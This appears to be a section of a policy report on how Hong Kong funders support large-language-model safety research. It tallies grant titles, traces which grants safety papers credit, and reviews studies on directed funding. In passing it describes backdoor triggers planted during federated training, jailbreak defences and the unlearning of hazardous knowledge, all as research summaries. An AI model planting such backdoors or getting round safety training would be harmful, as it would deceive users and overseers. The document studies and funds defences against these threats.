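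Among the team grants, HKUST published the titles of its 12 CRF awards for 2025/26. The TRS is the only RGC scheme that the table covers for every university. The titles for the first two TRS rounds in the table come from the RGC's *Theme-based Research Scheme (TRS) 2024/25 (Fourteenth Round) Funding Results* (2024) and its successor a year later. For 2026/27, HKU (2026), CityU (2026), CUHK (2026) and PolyU each announced two projects, accounting for all eight that the RGC funded. Cyberport's *Successful Applications of the Artificial Intelligence Subsidy Scheme* (2026) covers computing time up to 1 August 2026.

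A project counts as class B if it aims to make an AI model or learning method robust, private, fair, secure or trustworthy. The last column combines class C with projects that are not about AI, because many titles in statistics and computer systems do not make clear which group a project belongs to.

| List | Awards | Class A | Class B | Class C or not AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HKU computing school, GRF and ECS, probably 2024/25 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
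| HKU computing school, GRF and ECS, 2025/26 | 22 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| CityU computing college, GRF and ECS, 2025/26 | 27 | 0 | 5 | 22 |
| CityU data science department, GRF and ECS, 2026/27 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| PolyU data science and AI department, GRF and ECS, several rounds | 15 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| HKUST, CRF, 2025/26 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| All universities, TRS, 2024/25 to 2026/27 | 21 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| CityU computing college, NSFC, 2025–26 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
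| CityU computing college, ITF, 2025 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| All applicants, AISS, to August 2026 | 30 | 0 | 2 | 28 |

Some of these placements are debatable. HKU's "Safety-Driven Diffusion Policy for Embodied AI in Elderly Care" is in class B, although the danger it addresses is presumably a robot hurting an older person. A CityU project on differential privacy, which adds noise to statistics so that nobody can identify an individual, is in the last column because its title mentions no model. Two HKU projects on interpretable models are also in that column. Moving these three projects to class B would raise its total from 17 to 20 and leave class A at zero.

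The biggest gap in the table is CUHK. *54 Engineering projects awarded over HK$47 million* (CUHK, 2026) reports that the university's engineering faculty won 54 GRF and ECS awards in 2026/27, and the table includes none of them. CUHK (2026) also reported nine CRF awards for 2025/26, worth over HK$52 million in total, some of them in AI. The table also leaves out HKUST's grants to individual computer scientists. The lists that the table covers contain no class A awards, so a handful at these two universities would change what the table shows.

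The open-call lists contain surprisingly little about language models of any kind. Leaving out PolyU's, which may go back several years, they have 64 awards, and only six of the titles mention LLMs. Four of the six are about making the models more capable or efficient, or using them for another task:

- better communication between agents that run on LLMs;
- automatic design of algorithms with the help of LLMs;
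- mathematical reasoning;
- serving many users at once on a mixed set of computers.

The other two are class B projects on search engines, so this very small group of projects includes no safety researchers.

Chance could also explain some of the zeros. Suppose that 2% of winning proposals in these departments named LLM safety. If each award were an independent draw, the chance that a set of 64 contained none would be about 27% (0.98^64). If the true share were 5%, the chance would be about 4%. The lists are therefore good evidence that LLM safety is not a common subject for open-call grants at HKU and CityU, but they don't show whether it is rare or absent.

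### The nearest matches

The closest title is CityU's *Trustworthy Large Language Models: A Multifaceted Strategy for Truthfulness, Fairness, and Privacy Preservation*, a CRF team project that started on 30 June 2025. Xiangyu Zhao leads it with five co-principal investigators. The project's public record has no abstract, so it can only be classified by its title. It is not in the table because including it would mean adding the rest of CityU's CRF awards for that round.

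The TrustLLM study has eight dimensions and lists truthfulness, fairness and privacy separately from safety, which would put the project in class B. NVIDIA's framework includes bias and invented facts under safety, so a reader who followed it could reasonably move the project to class A. Nothing in the project's title suggests work on jailbreaks, deception or misuse.

Zhao's other grants suggest where the project came from. CityU lists a 2025/26 GRF award on "Information Retrieval in the Era of Large Language Models", with trustworthiness as one of its three aims, and an NSFC award on recommendation systems. Zhao also won a GRF award of about HK$0.9 million in 2026/27 for work on search engines and their robustness. A search engine that uses a language model can give a false answer or reveal someone's data, so researchers in that field have practical reasons to care about truthfulness and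 privacy. The two search projects are the only class B awards among the six open-call titles that mention LLMs, so the table counts one group's interest twice.

HKUST has a similar CRF project for 2025/26, "Building Trustworthy Large Language Model (LLM)-Integrated Applications: A Full-Stack Lifecycle Approach". Shuai Wang of its computer science department leads the project with partners at Lingnan University and CUHK. An LLM-integrated application is software that relies on a language model for part of its work, such as a customer-service program that looks up accounts. The subtitle suggests that the team will study the whole program from design to use. An attacker could do a lot of damage by tricking the model into misusing the software around it, and a project on that problem would count as LLM safety. The title doesn't make clear how much of the work concerns attacks, so the table puts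 the project in class B. HKUST put the total for its 12 CRF awards and one other grant at more than HK$77 million, an average of about HK$6 million each.

PolyU's project "Managing AI Risk for Businesses in Hong Kong", which won about HK$10.84 million from the TRS in 2026/27, is mostly business research, despite the "AI risk" in its title. Feng Tian, an associate professor of accounting and finance, leads it. According to PolyU's summary, the team will first study which firms and occupations are adopting AI and what that means for staff training. It will then examine the unauthorised use of generative AI in company disclosures and analysts' reports, and its effect on the quality of financial information. The team will also study compliance, operational and misinformation risks, and run yearly studies with industry partners to forecast new ones.

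The team plans to write algorithms that detect AI-generated misinformation. This is the planned result closest to LLM safety, because it would help against the misuse of language models. The others are policy reports and an open-access risk management service for companies. The project is in class B because of the detection work, though most of the project would fit better under AI governance. It is also evidence that a directed call with no safety topic can fund research on AI's risks if the applicant connects those risks to local business.

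Two HKU grants, both led by Ka Ho Chow, concern attacks on AI models, but neither mentions language models. They deal with federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without handing over their data. Hospitals, for example, might train a diagnostic model while each keeps its own patient records. Because nobody can inspect everyone's data, a dishonest participant could corrupt the model.

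HKU's *Arbitrary-Control Backdoor Threats in Federated Learning* is about backdoors, a form of corruption in which an attacker plants a hidden trigger during training. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input, then does what the attacker wants. Chow won HK$933,988 from the ECS in 2024/25 to study attacks and defences over 36 months.

The other grant, HKU's *Trustworthy Federated Learning Against Model Leakage*, deals with participants who leak the shared model or use their copy to work out how to fool it. Chow has three defences in mind:

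1. Give each participant a slightly altered copy, so that an attack built on one copy works less well against the original.
2. Let participants embed a controlled backdoor as a watermark, which would prove that they contributed to the model.
3. Put a distinct signature in each copy, so that investigators can trace a leak to its source.

The second defence turns the technique that Chow studies as a threat in the ECS project into protection. Its funding, HK$500,000 over 60 months, comes from a start-up allowance for returning recipients of awards from the Croucher Foundation, a Hong Kong charity, rather than from the RGC. The table omits it because it is not a public grant.

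Both of Chow's grants clearly belong to class B. Their titles and stated aims are about models in general, and the leakage project's example of a trigger is an image. Backdoors and leaks can also affect language models, though, and a method developed for federated learning might transfer to them.

The last near match is LSCM's *A Smart Sanitization Process for Enhancing Personal Data Privacy*, an ITF-backed project worth HK$2.79 million that runs through 2026. A search by title could easily miss it because only the abstract shows that it is about chatbots. People often put sensitive details in a question because the answer depends on them, and the service then processes the question on computers the user does not control. The provider might train a model on the details, or a search engine might index them.

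The team is building software that cleans a question on the user's side before sending it to a chatbot. One method encrypts details such as identity numbers but keeps their format, so the chatbot still receives something that looks like an identity number. Another adds noise to the wording while trying to preserve what the model needs for a useful answer. A third uses examples in the prompt to teach a model to do the cleaning. All three methods have to run on modest local machines.

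This is a privacy project, so it fits best in class B. It protects users from the service but does nothing to stop the model from misbehaving. The award confirms that the ITF will fund protection around language models when ordinary users and companies can benefit, as the fund's rules suggest.

### Capability projects beside them

The larger sums have gone to projects that build or apply AI. The most prominent is Collaborative Generative AI (Co-GenAI), a Theme-based Research Scheme (TRS) project that PolyU leads with CUHK, HKU and HKUST. The Research Grants Council's *Theme-based Research Scheme (TRS) 2025/26 (Fifteenth Round) Funding Results* (2025) lists its budget as HK$62.6 million. The RGC pays HK$41.8 million and the universities pay the remaining third, compared with 10% to 16% for the other five projects in that round. PolyU and its partners were evidently willing to put a good deal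 of their own money into generative AI.

The table compares this project with others of both kinds.

| Project | Funder | Amount (HK$ million) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynapseCity, AI for emergency response (CityU) | TRS 2026/27 | 55.69 | C |
| Co-GenAI (PolyU) | TRS 2025/26 | 41.79 from the RGC | C |
| Social robots with LLMs to relieve stress (six universities) | TRS 2024/25 | 35.21 from the RGC | C |
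| Machine learning on mixed types of chip (LSCM) | ITF | 11.69 | C |
| Managing AI risk for businesses (PolyU) | TRS 2026/27 | 10.84 | B |
| Robust federated learning (CityU) | RGC senior fellowship | About 8.0 | B |
| Removing personal data from prompts (LSCM) | ITF | 2.79 | B |
| Backdoors in federated learning (HKU) | ECS 2024/25 | 0.93 | B |

The comparison is fairest within a single scheme. In the TRS, the RGC put nearly four times as much into Co-GenAI as PolyU reports for its business risk project. At LSCM, the chip project received about four times as much as the privacy one, though it lasts twice as long. LSCM's *Machine Learning Platform for Heterogeneous Accelerator Clusters* cites US export restrictions, which make advanced processors hard to buy in Hong Kong, as the reason for the chip project. Software that lets different makers' chips work together has to be tested on a stock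 of expensive chips, while a prompt filter has to run on an ordinary computer. Some of the difference in funding therefore reflects cost and is weak evidence of which subject the funder prefers.

In these calls, "safety" can include public safety, as SynapseCity shows. Jianping Wang's team at CityU will use a group of cooperating AI agents to share information between departments during storms and other emergencies. More than 20 organisations support the project, including the fire services, the police and the Hong Kong Observatory. It closely fits the TRS example of AI for "enhancing safety of the society". If the agents pass on a false report during a flood, people could get hurt, so the team will presumably have to check how the agents fail. That work would count as LLM safety if the agents run on language models, but it would be a small part of a project with another purpose.

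The social robots raise the same issue, since they could give harmful advice to people under stress. A careful team would test for that, but the RGC published only the title and budget in its results, so the size of any safety component is unknown.

Some class B researchers receive large awards. CityU (2024) announced about HK$8 million for Xiaohua Jia's senior fellowship on checking what participants contribute to federated learning. The fellowship is one of the RGC's most selective awards. Jia is also a co-principal investigator on the trustworthy LLM project, so experience in machine learning security can lead a researcher into work on language models.

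### Computing time and start-up money

The AISS list is the best place to look for public support of LLM research, because 20 of its 30 successful applications have a research area that refers to language models. Cyberport's labels for these areas include large language models, medical large language models, AI agents, embodied AI, generative AI, new materials and synthetic biology, but no application is labelled AI safety.

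Universities made 12 of the 30 applications, government departments six, start-ups six, other companies four and research centres two. Both class B projects come from universities. PolyU's project aims to build a global centre for "Safe, Trustworthy, and Ethical" geospatial AI, which works with maps and satellite data. Cyberport classes the project as an environmental language model. HKU's project would develop a "Reliable and Interpretable" model for medical reasoning, though "reliable" may mean little more than accurate.

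The Hong Kong Police Force's cyber security bureau has an identity check that detects deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, voices or videos made with AI. Deepfakes are a misuse of generative AI, but the check does not change the models that produce them. It is in the last column of the table with the bureau's other project, which uses AI to analyse cyber threats.

The start-up InfiX(HK).ai appears on the list with a "Co-GenAI" platform. The platform has the same name as PolyU's TRS project, which suggests that the two are connected and that the same line of work has public money for both research and computing. No safety project in these lists has a comparable pair of awards.

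The AISS list may be incomplete, because Cyberport includes only details that applicants have agreed to disclose. A company testing its own model for weaknesses would have some reason to decline. The list probably omits few university projects, since professors usually want people to know about their grants.

RAISe+ is harder to classify. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's June paper counted 22 AI-related projects, or 30% of the scheme's 73, in fields such as health care, supply chains and visual sensors. The third batch, in April 2026, had 24 projects worth more than HK$1 billion, an average of over HK$41 million each. *24 tech research projects funded*, a government news report (2026), lists fields including health and medical sciences, new materials and energy, AI and robotics, computer science, electronics and advanced manufacturing. HKUST has 19 of the 73 projects.

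The 22 could include a company that sells guardrails for chatbots, under computer science or AI, but none of the government's examples appears to be one. RAISe+ funds teams that are ready to start a business, so its awards also reflect research that began several years ago, when few people in Hong Kong were working on LLM safety.

### What the winners cannot reveal

A list of awards leaves out rejected proposals, so it cannot show whether a subject has few awards because reviewers dislike it or because hardly anyone proposes it.

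Suppose the RGC receives 1,000 computing proposals in a round and funds 300, six of them on LLM safety. The 30% success rate is close to the real rate for GRF computing proposals. The invented numbers below show two situations that would lead to the same list of winners.

| | Few people applied | Reviewers marked safety down |
|---|---|---|
| Safety proposals submitted | 20 | 60 |
| Safety proposals funded | 6 | 6 |
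| Success rate for safety | 30% | 10% |
| Other proposals submitted | 980 | 940 |
| Other proposals funded | 294 | 294 |
| Success rate for other subjects | 30% | 31% |

In both cases 2% of the awards go to safety, so a reader could not tell them apart from the 300 winning titles alone. In the first case reviewers treat safety like any other subject, and persuading more professors to apply would lead to more safety grants. In the second case more applications would help much less, and the RGC would need to look at its reviewers and criteria.

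Even a success rate of 10% would not prove that reviewers were biased. The RGC's track-record criterion could count against applicants in a new subject, and their proposals might also be weaker on average. A fair test would compare proposals of similar quality from applicants with similar records.

Some safety work also can't be identified from grant titles because it goes on under another name, such as machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model. PolyU's *Grants and Collaborations* lists a GRF award of HK$1.04 million to Haibo Hu for unlearning and differential privacy, with a title that refers to the "right to be forgotten". The obvious use is deleting someone's personal data, but a group with that expertise could also, under the same title, try to make a language model forget how to produce a poison. CityU has an unlearning grant too, on how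 to give people incentives to take part.

Grant titles also lag behind current research. Academics wrote their 2025/26 proposals in 2024 and will work on those projects until about 2028. A professor who became interested in jailbreaks in 2025 may well have started studying them under an older grant for something else.

The RGC could fill much of this gap without releasing any rejected proposals. For the 2024/25 round, the University Grants Committee (2024) published the number of applications and awards for each university and discipline, but computing is a single discipline in that breakdown. HKU's record of Chow's backdoor grant has four keywords: backdoor attack, backdoor defence, federated learning and security. If the RGC collects keywords like these from every applicant, it could publish the number of proposals and awards for each one. The numbers of proposals received and funded under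 "large language model safety" would be enough to choose between the two columns above.

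## Which grants LLM safety papers credit

Researchers usually name their funders and grant numbers at the end of a paper. These statements can link a safety paper to a grant that a title search for "LLM safety" would miss. In every case below where the grant's subject is known, that subject is either broader than LLM safety or different from it.

### Seven papers and their funders

This section's table covers seven papers from 2024 to 2026. Four are on a list of results that Bo Han, a computer scientist at Hong Kong Baptist University (HKBU), publishes for one grant. The other three came from searches for LLM safety papers with Hong Kong funding, and at least two of those searches named the RGC. Unfunded papers were very unlikely to be selected this way, so the table can show which grants safety researchers combine but not how often they work without one. Seven papers are also too few to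 estimate citywide percentages, and none is identifiably from CUHK or HKU.

Three of the papers on Han's list are about unlearning: *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024), *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (2025) and *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025). Unlearning is part of LLM safety when the model is meant to forget dangerous material. One test in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous biology knowledge. After unlearning, the model's accuracy on them fell from 64% to 26% (guessing would score 25%), while its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 58% to 54%.

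In the fourth paper from Han's list, *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), Cao, Xu and colleagues train models to resist jailbreaks. Of the remaining three, *CoSafe* (2024) is a PolyU-funded test of how safely models behave in conversations with several turns, *JBShield* (2025) is another defence against jailbreaks, and *Into the Gray Zone* (2026) is about how the subject of a conversation can blur a model's safety limits. *JBShield* and *Into the Gray Zone* credit RGC grants, but their lead authors may work outside Hong Kong. A programme of Shaanxi, a province in north-west China, also helped fund *JBShield*.

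The table gives the number of grants or awards that each paper credits.

| Paper | RGC | ITF | NSFC | Guangdong | Other mainland | Company | Hong Kong university | Macau or foreign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Effective Evaluations* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 13 |
| *Exploring Criteria* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
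| Cao and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| *CoSafe* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| *JBShield* | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| *Into the Gray Zone* | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All seven | 15 | 2 | 11 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 18 | 63 |

The papers credit nine grants each on average. Six of the seven credit the RGC and five credit the NSFC. This fits the rules of both funders, whose grants for individuals let professors choose the subject. The RGC figure is high partly because some searches named the RGC.

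The ITF appears twice. *Into the Gray Zone* credits a platform project under the Innovation and Technology Support Programme, the kind that normally needs a company sponsor. The funding statement gives only the project's number, but the paper may well be a by-product of something easier to sell, such as a filter or testing tool.

None of the seven papers credits a Shenzhen grant, though Shenzhen does fund LLM safety research within the city. *ChineseSafe* (2024), a Chinese-language safety benchmark, credits the city's Fundamental Research Program and thanks a laboratory run jointly by a company and Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. The table has so few papers that the absence of Shenzhen grants among the Hong Kong ones could easily be chance.

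### Grants older than the problem

Several of these papers credit RGC grants that applicants probably proposed before jailbreaks and chatbot safety were common subjects. The RGC seems to put the year of the round in its grant numbers. For instance, HKBU dates Han's collaborative grant, C2005-24Y, to 2024/25. If the others follow this pattern, nine of the 11 RGC credits in *CoSafe*, *JBShield* and *Into the Gray Zone* are for grants from 2022 or earlier. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022.

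*JBShield* and *Into the Gray Zone*, safety papers from 2025 and 2026, both credit grant R6021-20, though the number has an extra letter in *JBShield*. The grant comes from the Research Impact Fund, an RGC scheme for research with benefits outside academia. It apparently dates from the 2020 round, so its proposal is very unlikely to have mentioned jailbreaks.

A professor working on computer security can evidently move to language models without first applying for a new grant. This helps safety research, because getting a new grant takes most of a year. It also means that the RGC chose the researcher some years earlier to study a different subject, and did not really choose to support this work.

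### Bo Han's grants at HKBU

Han's Trustworthy Machine Learning and Reasoning group is the best-documented case, because Han keeps a public page for each of several grants, with a summary and a list of papers. The group's grants have moved from federated learning to foundation models and then to AI agents.

| Grant | Subject | Amount | Place of safety in its stated aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFC General Program, 62376235 | Trustworthy federated learning | Not on Han's page | None for language models |
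| YCRG, C2005-24Y | Trustworthy foundation models | Over HK$4 million | One of four aims |
| GRF, 12200725 | Federated learning for foundation models | Not on Han's page | Data leaks and tampered data |
| RGC Research Fellowship, 2026/27 | Trustworthy and efficient reasoning agents | Over HK$5.6 million | One of four targets |

By title, all four belong in class B at most.

The summary of the NSFC grant on federated learning deals with poor data, competing participants and models of different designs. Han, in *NSFC General Program*, lists 20 papers under the grant, all about federated learning. Two LLM safety papers, *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* and *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, also credit the grant but are not on Han's list.

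Since the General Program is closed to Hong Kong's own host institutions, a mainland institution must have managed this award.

**Foundation models.** The RGC's Young Collaborative Research Grant (YCRG) is where safety enters the group's stated aims. According to Hong Kong Baptist University's *Dr Han Bo attains Young Collaborative Research Grant*, Han won over HK$4 million in the 2024/25 round with a team that included two HKBU colleagues and other local researchers. The title, "Towards Trustworthy Foundation Models under Imperfect Scenarios", is almost as vague as the invented title "Robust and Trustworthy Foundation Models" that served as the doubtful case when this report set out its three classes. The abstract settles the doubt. Han's *RGC Young Collaborative Research Grant* names four aims and sorts 22 papers among them:

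- robustness against noisy inputs, with seven papers;
- safety against adversarial prompts, with six;
- fairness against biased training data, with four;
- reliability against insufficient knowledge, with five.

"Adversarial prompts" are inputs designed to make a model misbehave, and jailbreaks are the main example. Safety in this sense makes up 27% of the papers. If every paper had cost the same, safety's share of the HK$4 million would be about HK$1.1 million, a little more than one average GRF award. The real split is unknown, and some of these papers may have cost the grant nothing.

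The table of seven includes four of the six safety papers. The three on unlearning credit the YCRG. The fourth, the jailbreak paper by Cao and colleagues, does not. It acknowledges support for Cao and Han from an NSFC major research plan, a faculty research award from the technology company ByteDance and an incentive scheme in HKBU's computer science department.

So the paper closest to the grant's safety aim credits other funding. Han may list papers by subject, including those that other grants funded. The conference version could also have a different funding acknowledgement.

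The jailbreak paper is a good example of the group's work under this aim. Cao and colleagues train a model to draft a short summary of the answer it would give, check the summary against safety policies, and only then reply. They reason that the harm is usually plain in the answer, even though the request can be well disguised. They built a training set of about 80,000 examples and fine-tuned two small open models on it.

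On one set of tests, the Llama model's share of safe answers rose from 50% to 90%, and to 99% after a further stage of training. The model also became slightly less likely to refuse harmless questions, but its average score on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests fell from 62% to 60%, and to 58% after the further stage.

Cao did the work at Seed, ByteDance's AI research arm, and trained the models on eight high-end Nvidia processors. The same paper reports that 500 examples gave results comparable to the full set. A university group without a company's computers could therefore afford much of this kind of research on an ordinary grant.

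Han was working on jailbreaks before the YCRG. Cao and colleagues cite a paper on the subject that Han co-wrote in 2023, the year before the grant's round. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* first appeared in June 2024. If the RGC followed the same calendar as in its 2023 round, it announced Han's award around the start of 2025, so the group must have added the grant credit in a later version.

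The money probably arrived later still, around June 2025, since a YCRG with two PolyU researchers as co-investigators, apparently from the previous round, started in June 2024. Four of the 22 papers on Han's list, including two of the six on safety, appeared in April 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, so Han's YCRG can't have caused them. It could have paid for the three safety papers at ICLR in 2026, and it may have helped to keep students on the subject.

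One would expect this order of events, because the RGC's criteria favor applicants with a track record. Han had published on jailbreaks and could then apply for a grant to continue that work.

Han's RGC General Research Fund (GRF) grant returns to federated learning and applies it to foundation models, using health care as its example. Two of the project's three questions concern security. One is how attackers might recover private data while a model trains, and the other is how to cope with maliciously altered data. Han had not yet listed any papers under the grant.

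*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* credits this grant as well as the YCRG, although it is about neither health care nor shared training. The paper shows that common unlearning methods push a model away from one exact wording but leave it able to give the same information in other words. The remedy is to train the model against its own likely rephrasings too. Privacy is a possible link to the GRF project, since a hospital might want to remove a patient's information from a model. But the paper first appeared in October 2025, and GRF projects often begin in January, as PolyU's recent ones did, so the work was probably complete before the GRF money started.

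**Agents.** In 2026 Han became an RGC Research Fellow, with over HK$5.6 million for 60 months. Hong Kong Baptist University's *Two HKBU scholars named RGC Senior Research Fellow and Research Fellow* describes the project as AI safety, including in its headline. The project is titled "Towards Building Trustworthy and Efficient Reasoning Agents with Foundation Models". It targets reasoning ability, robustness to changing surroundings, safe interaction, and efficiency over long chains of reasoning.

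Two of those four would make agents more capable or cheaper to run. The safety problems that HKBU mentions are false answers, unreliable use of tools and physical danger, which are failures of an agent that is not under attack. Such failures can do harm, so part of the project falls within LLM safety, but the whole HK$5.6 million should not be counted as safety funding. The fellowship also frees Han from teaching and administrative duties, according to The Standard. Han could spend that time on any of the group's interests, including jailbreaks.

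TMLR Group's description of its own research fits this pattern. It lists two directions for its work on foundation models, and neither mentions jailbreaks or misuse. The first is to make the models more trustworthy and efficient, so that they reason better and can be used more widely. The second is to build cause and effect into them. Han's students regularly work on safety, but the grants and headings they work under would look much the same if they didn't.

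### An auditing paper from a cloud computing grant

The abstract of Han's YCRG at least mentions safety. A CityU project on private serverless inference shows a wider gap between a grant and one of its papers. Private serverless inference means running a model on a cloud company's computers only when a request comes in, without letting the company read the request. The RGC supports the project through the Collaborative Research Fund, and another university apparently leads it.

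City University of Hong Kong lists three outputs for the project, which began on 1 June 2024. One is about the risks of databases that answer encrypted queries, and another is about dealing with abusive messages in encrypted chat services. The third, *CALM* by Zheng, Wang and colleagues, is about auditing language models. *CALM* searches for cases where a model gives illegal, immoral or unsafe answers, when the auditor can query the model but cannot look inside it. Four of the six authors are at CityU and the others are at Fudan University and Xi'an Jiaotong University.

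This paper is clearly LLM safety research and would belong in class A if it were a grant. The title of the project behind it suggests class B at most, so someone searching for safety grants would have missed it.

The connection seems to be Cong Wang of CityU, an author of all three outputs, whose research on protecting data on other people's computers is the right background for testing a model there. The dates again make it doubtful that the grant prompted the work. *CALM* appeared in early 2025 at the AAAI conference, whose deadline was in August 2024, about ten weeks after the project began.

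### Company money beside public grants

PolyU's data privacy group, whose members include Haibo Hu and Qingqing Ye, publishes a list of its grants with most of the amounts. PolyU lists seven GRF and ECS awards to the two professors, with start dates from 2022 to 2025 and a total value of HK$7.0 million. The award titles refer to federated learning, unlearning and several kinds of private data collection, but not to language models or foundation models.

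Three other projects do mention large models:

- a Huawei project on testing for the theft of foundation models and defending against it (2024–26);
- a Huawei project called MyGPTShield, on a service that protects private information in people's prompts (2024–26);
- an RMB100,000 grant from a state key laboratory for blockchain and data security, on protecting the data used to fine-tune large models (2024–26).

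Here the company and a very small public fund supported work on language models before the RGC did. Part of the reason must be speed, since the two professors wrote their GRF proposals the year before each award, whereas a company can agree to a project when a problem comes up. Company grants can also pay more per year, if only for a short time. One industrial grant to Ye, on data privacy in analysis done on people's own devices, paid HK$495,000 for 2024 alone, while Hu's latest GRF award comes to about HK$346,000 a year.

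The two Huawei projects fit the argument that companies pay for protection they can use. Huawei develops language models, so it has an interest in stopping competitors from copying them, and customers are more likely to trust a chatbot that can't see their personal details. Both projects are class B, and neither is about models that help people do harm.

*CoSafe* is a partial exception. Its funding statement first lists a gift from Noah's Ark Lab, Huawei's AI research laboratory, then RGC, ITF, NSFC and PolyU funding. A gift, like an open call, usually leaves the researcher free to choose the subject, and this work produced a public test of whether models behave safely. The form of company funding may therefore matter as much as its source. A group that wants to study misuse will find a gift or a faculty award more useful than a contract with a named task.

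Hu and Ye at PolyU have also held mainland public grants, two from the NSFC's General Program and one from its Young Scientists Fund, worth RMB1.6 million in total. The General Program grants must have come through a mainland host, as Han's did. The Young Scientists grant must have too, because it began in January 2022, before the first awards to Hong Kong hosts.

### How much a funding statement can prove

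The 63 credits in the table don't divide neatly into shares of the work. Counting every paper that mentions the RGC gives the council six papers out of seven, or 86%. The alternative is to divide each paper equally among its grants:

1/13 + 1/11 + 2/9 + 0 + 1/5 + 7/17 + 3/5 ≈ 1.6 papers

This count gives the RGC a 23% share. Both figures come from the same seven statements, and neither is right, because dividing credit equally treats a fellowship worth millions like a small departmental award. A claim that a funder "supported" most of a city's safety papers depends heavily on how credit is counted.

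Some funding statements are a little more precise. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* uses authors' initials to link the RGC, NSFC, Guangdong and HKBU funding to Han and two others, and five Australian grants to two more. This separates the Hong Kong group's funding from that of its partners abroad, but doesn't show which grants paid for students' time and which paid for conference travel.

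Professors also have reasons to credit a grant that contributed little. Because of the NSFC's rule on final reports, a group with a report to write will want the grant number on as many related papers as it can justify. Some of these papers may be only loosely related to the grant's topic, as the unlearning papers under a federated learning grant suggest. A good paper that credits several grants can go into several reports.

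TMLR Group names nine companies that have given it awards or resources, including Microsoft, Google, Alibaba and Tencent, but ByteDance is the only one mentioned in the four statements from Han's list. The other eight may have supported different papers, or given computing time that nobody thought to acknowledge. The ByteDance credit is for a faculty award and doesn't mention the processors or who paid Cao during the work at the company.

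Salaries and studentships are the largest omission from the funding statements. No statement in the table mentions the block grant or the Hong Kong PhD Fellowship. At the fellowship's rate, one student costs about HK$1.02 million over three years. That is nearly as much as the six safety papers would together receive from an equal division of Han's YCRG, which is HK$1.1 million. If a student on a university stipend did all the work on a jailbreak paper, its funding statement might still credit only the supervisor's grants.

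## Studies and testimony on whether grants change what scientists study

Funding statements cannot show what a group would have studied without its grants, so economists have compared scientists who won money for a named topic with similar scientists who did not. These studies suggest that such money mostly attracts people who already work near the topic, but their results differ on whether winning it moves scientists' work any closer. None of the studies below follows LLM safety groups in Hong Kong, so their results apply only partly to those groups.

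### Calls on named topics

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to change a scientist's research direction. He used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research and sets aside US$2 million to US$3 million at a time for narrow topics such as childhood brain tumours. Winners and losers could be compared fairly because unrelated limits on the NIH's budget left some applicants unfunded whose proposals were as good as those of the winners. Myers (2019) explained in *Scientist led or mission oriented* that the winners published more than the losers and wrote papers closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

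Myers then used scientists' decisions about whether to apply to estimate that a scientist would expect about US$4 million (HK$31 million) to take on a project 30% different from earlier work. Closeness to the topic affected these decisions far more than the sum on offer. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic had roughly 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile of closeness.

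Myers's figure of HK$31 million is nearly 40 average GRF awards. An AI group should be much cheaper to redirect than a medical laboratory, because a professor who moves from fooling image classifiers to jailbreaking chatbots can keep the same processors and some of the same code. But even a tenth of that figure would be almost four awards.

Students are harder to redirect. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, a 2026 paper on doctoral applicants at a US university, is one of the few studies of them. Among applicants who enrolled, the average change of field was associated with a 10.7% lower graduation rate. Moving between two topics in machine learning is a much smaller change than moving between disciplines, so the effect on graduation is probably smaller for a student who switches to LLM safety.

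*Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026) examined directed grant calls in Sweden in science, engineering and medicine, including one on software systems. The numbers here come from an earlier version, *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (2023). In 21 calls between 2011 and 2018, 931 scientists submitted 1,234 applications, of which 152 won. The researchers used software to compare the text of each call with the titles and abstracts of each scientist's papers from five years before the call to five years after. They matched applicants with non-applicants who had similar records.

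After a funding call, applicants shifted their research towards its topic by 12.3% of a standard deviation more than non-applicants did. Rejected applicants shifted almost as much, by 11.6%, and the study found no significant difference between them and the winners.

This may be because writing a proposal gives people ideas and partners that they go on to use without the grant. Or scientists may have applied because they were already planning to change topics, which their published papers would not show. Mancuso and Broström do not claim to have settled which explanation is right. If writing proposals does change what people study, an RGC call on LLM safety could influence many more groups than it funded. Hong Kong professors could often carry on after a rejection, because jailbreak studies are cheap and students often have other funding.

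Newer American evidence is more favourable to directed funding. Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026), in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, found that funded scientists moved closer to the topic of their grant than matched controls did. The shift was largest for ARPA-E, a US energy agency that recruits scientists from other fields, and smaller for general calls from the National Science Foundation. The GRF resembles those general calls. To work like ARPA-E, a safety theme would have to welcome newcomers, but the RGC's track-record criterion works against them.

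### Grants that leave the topic open

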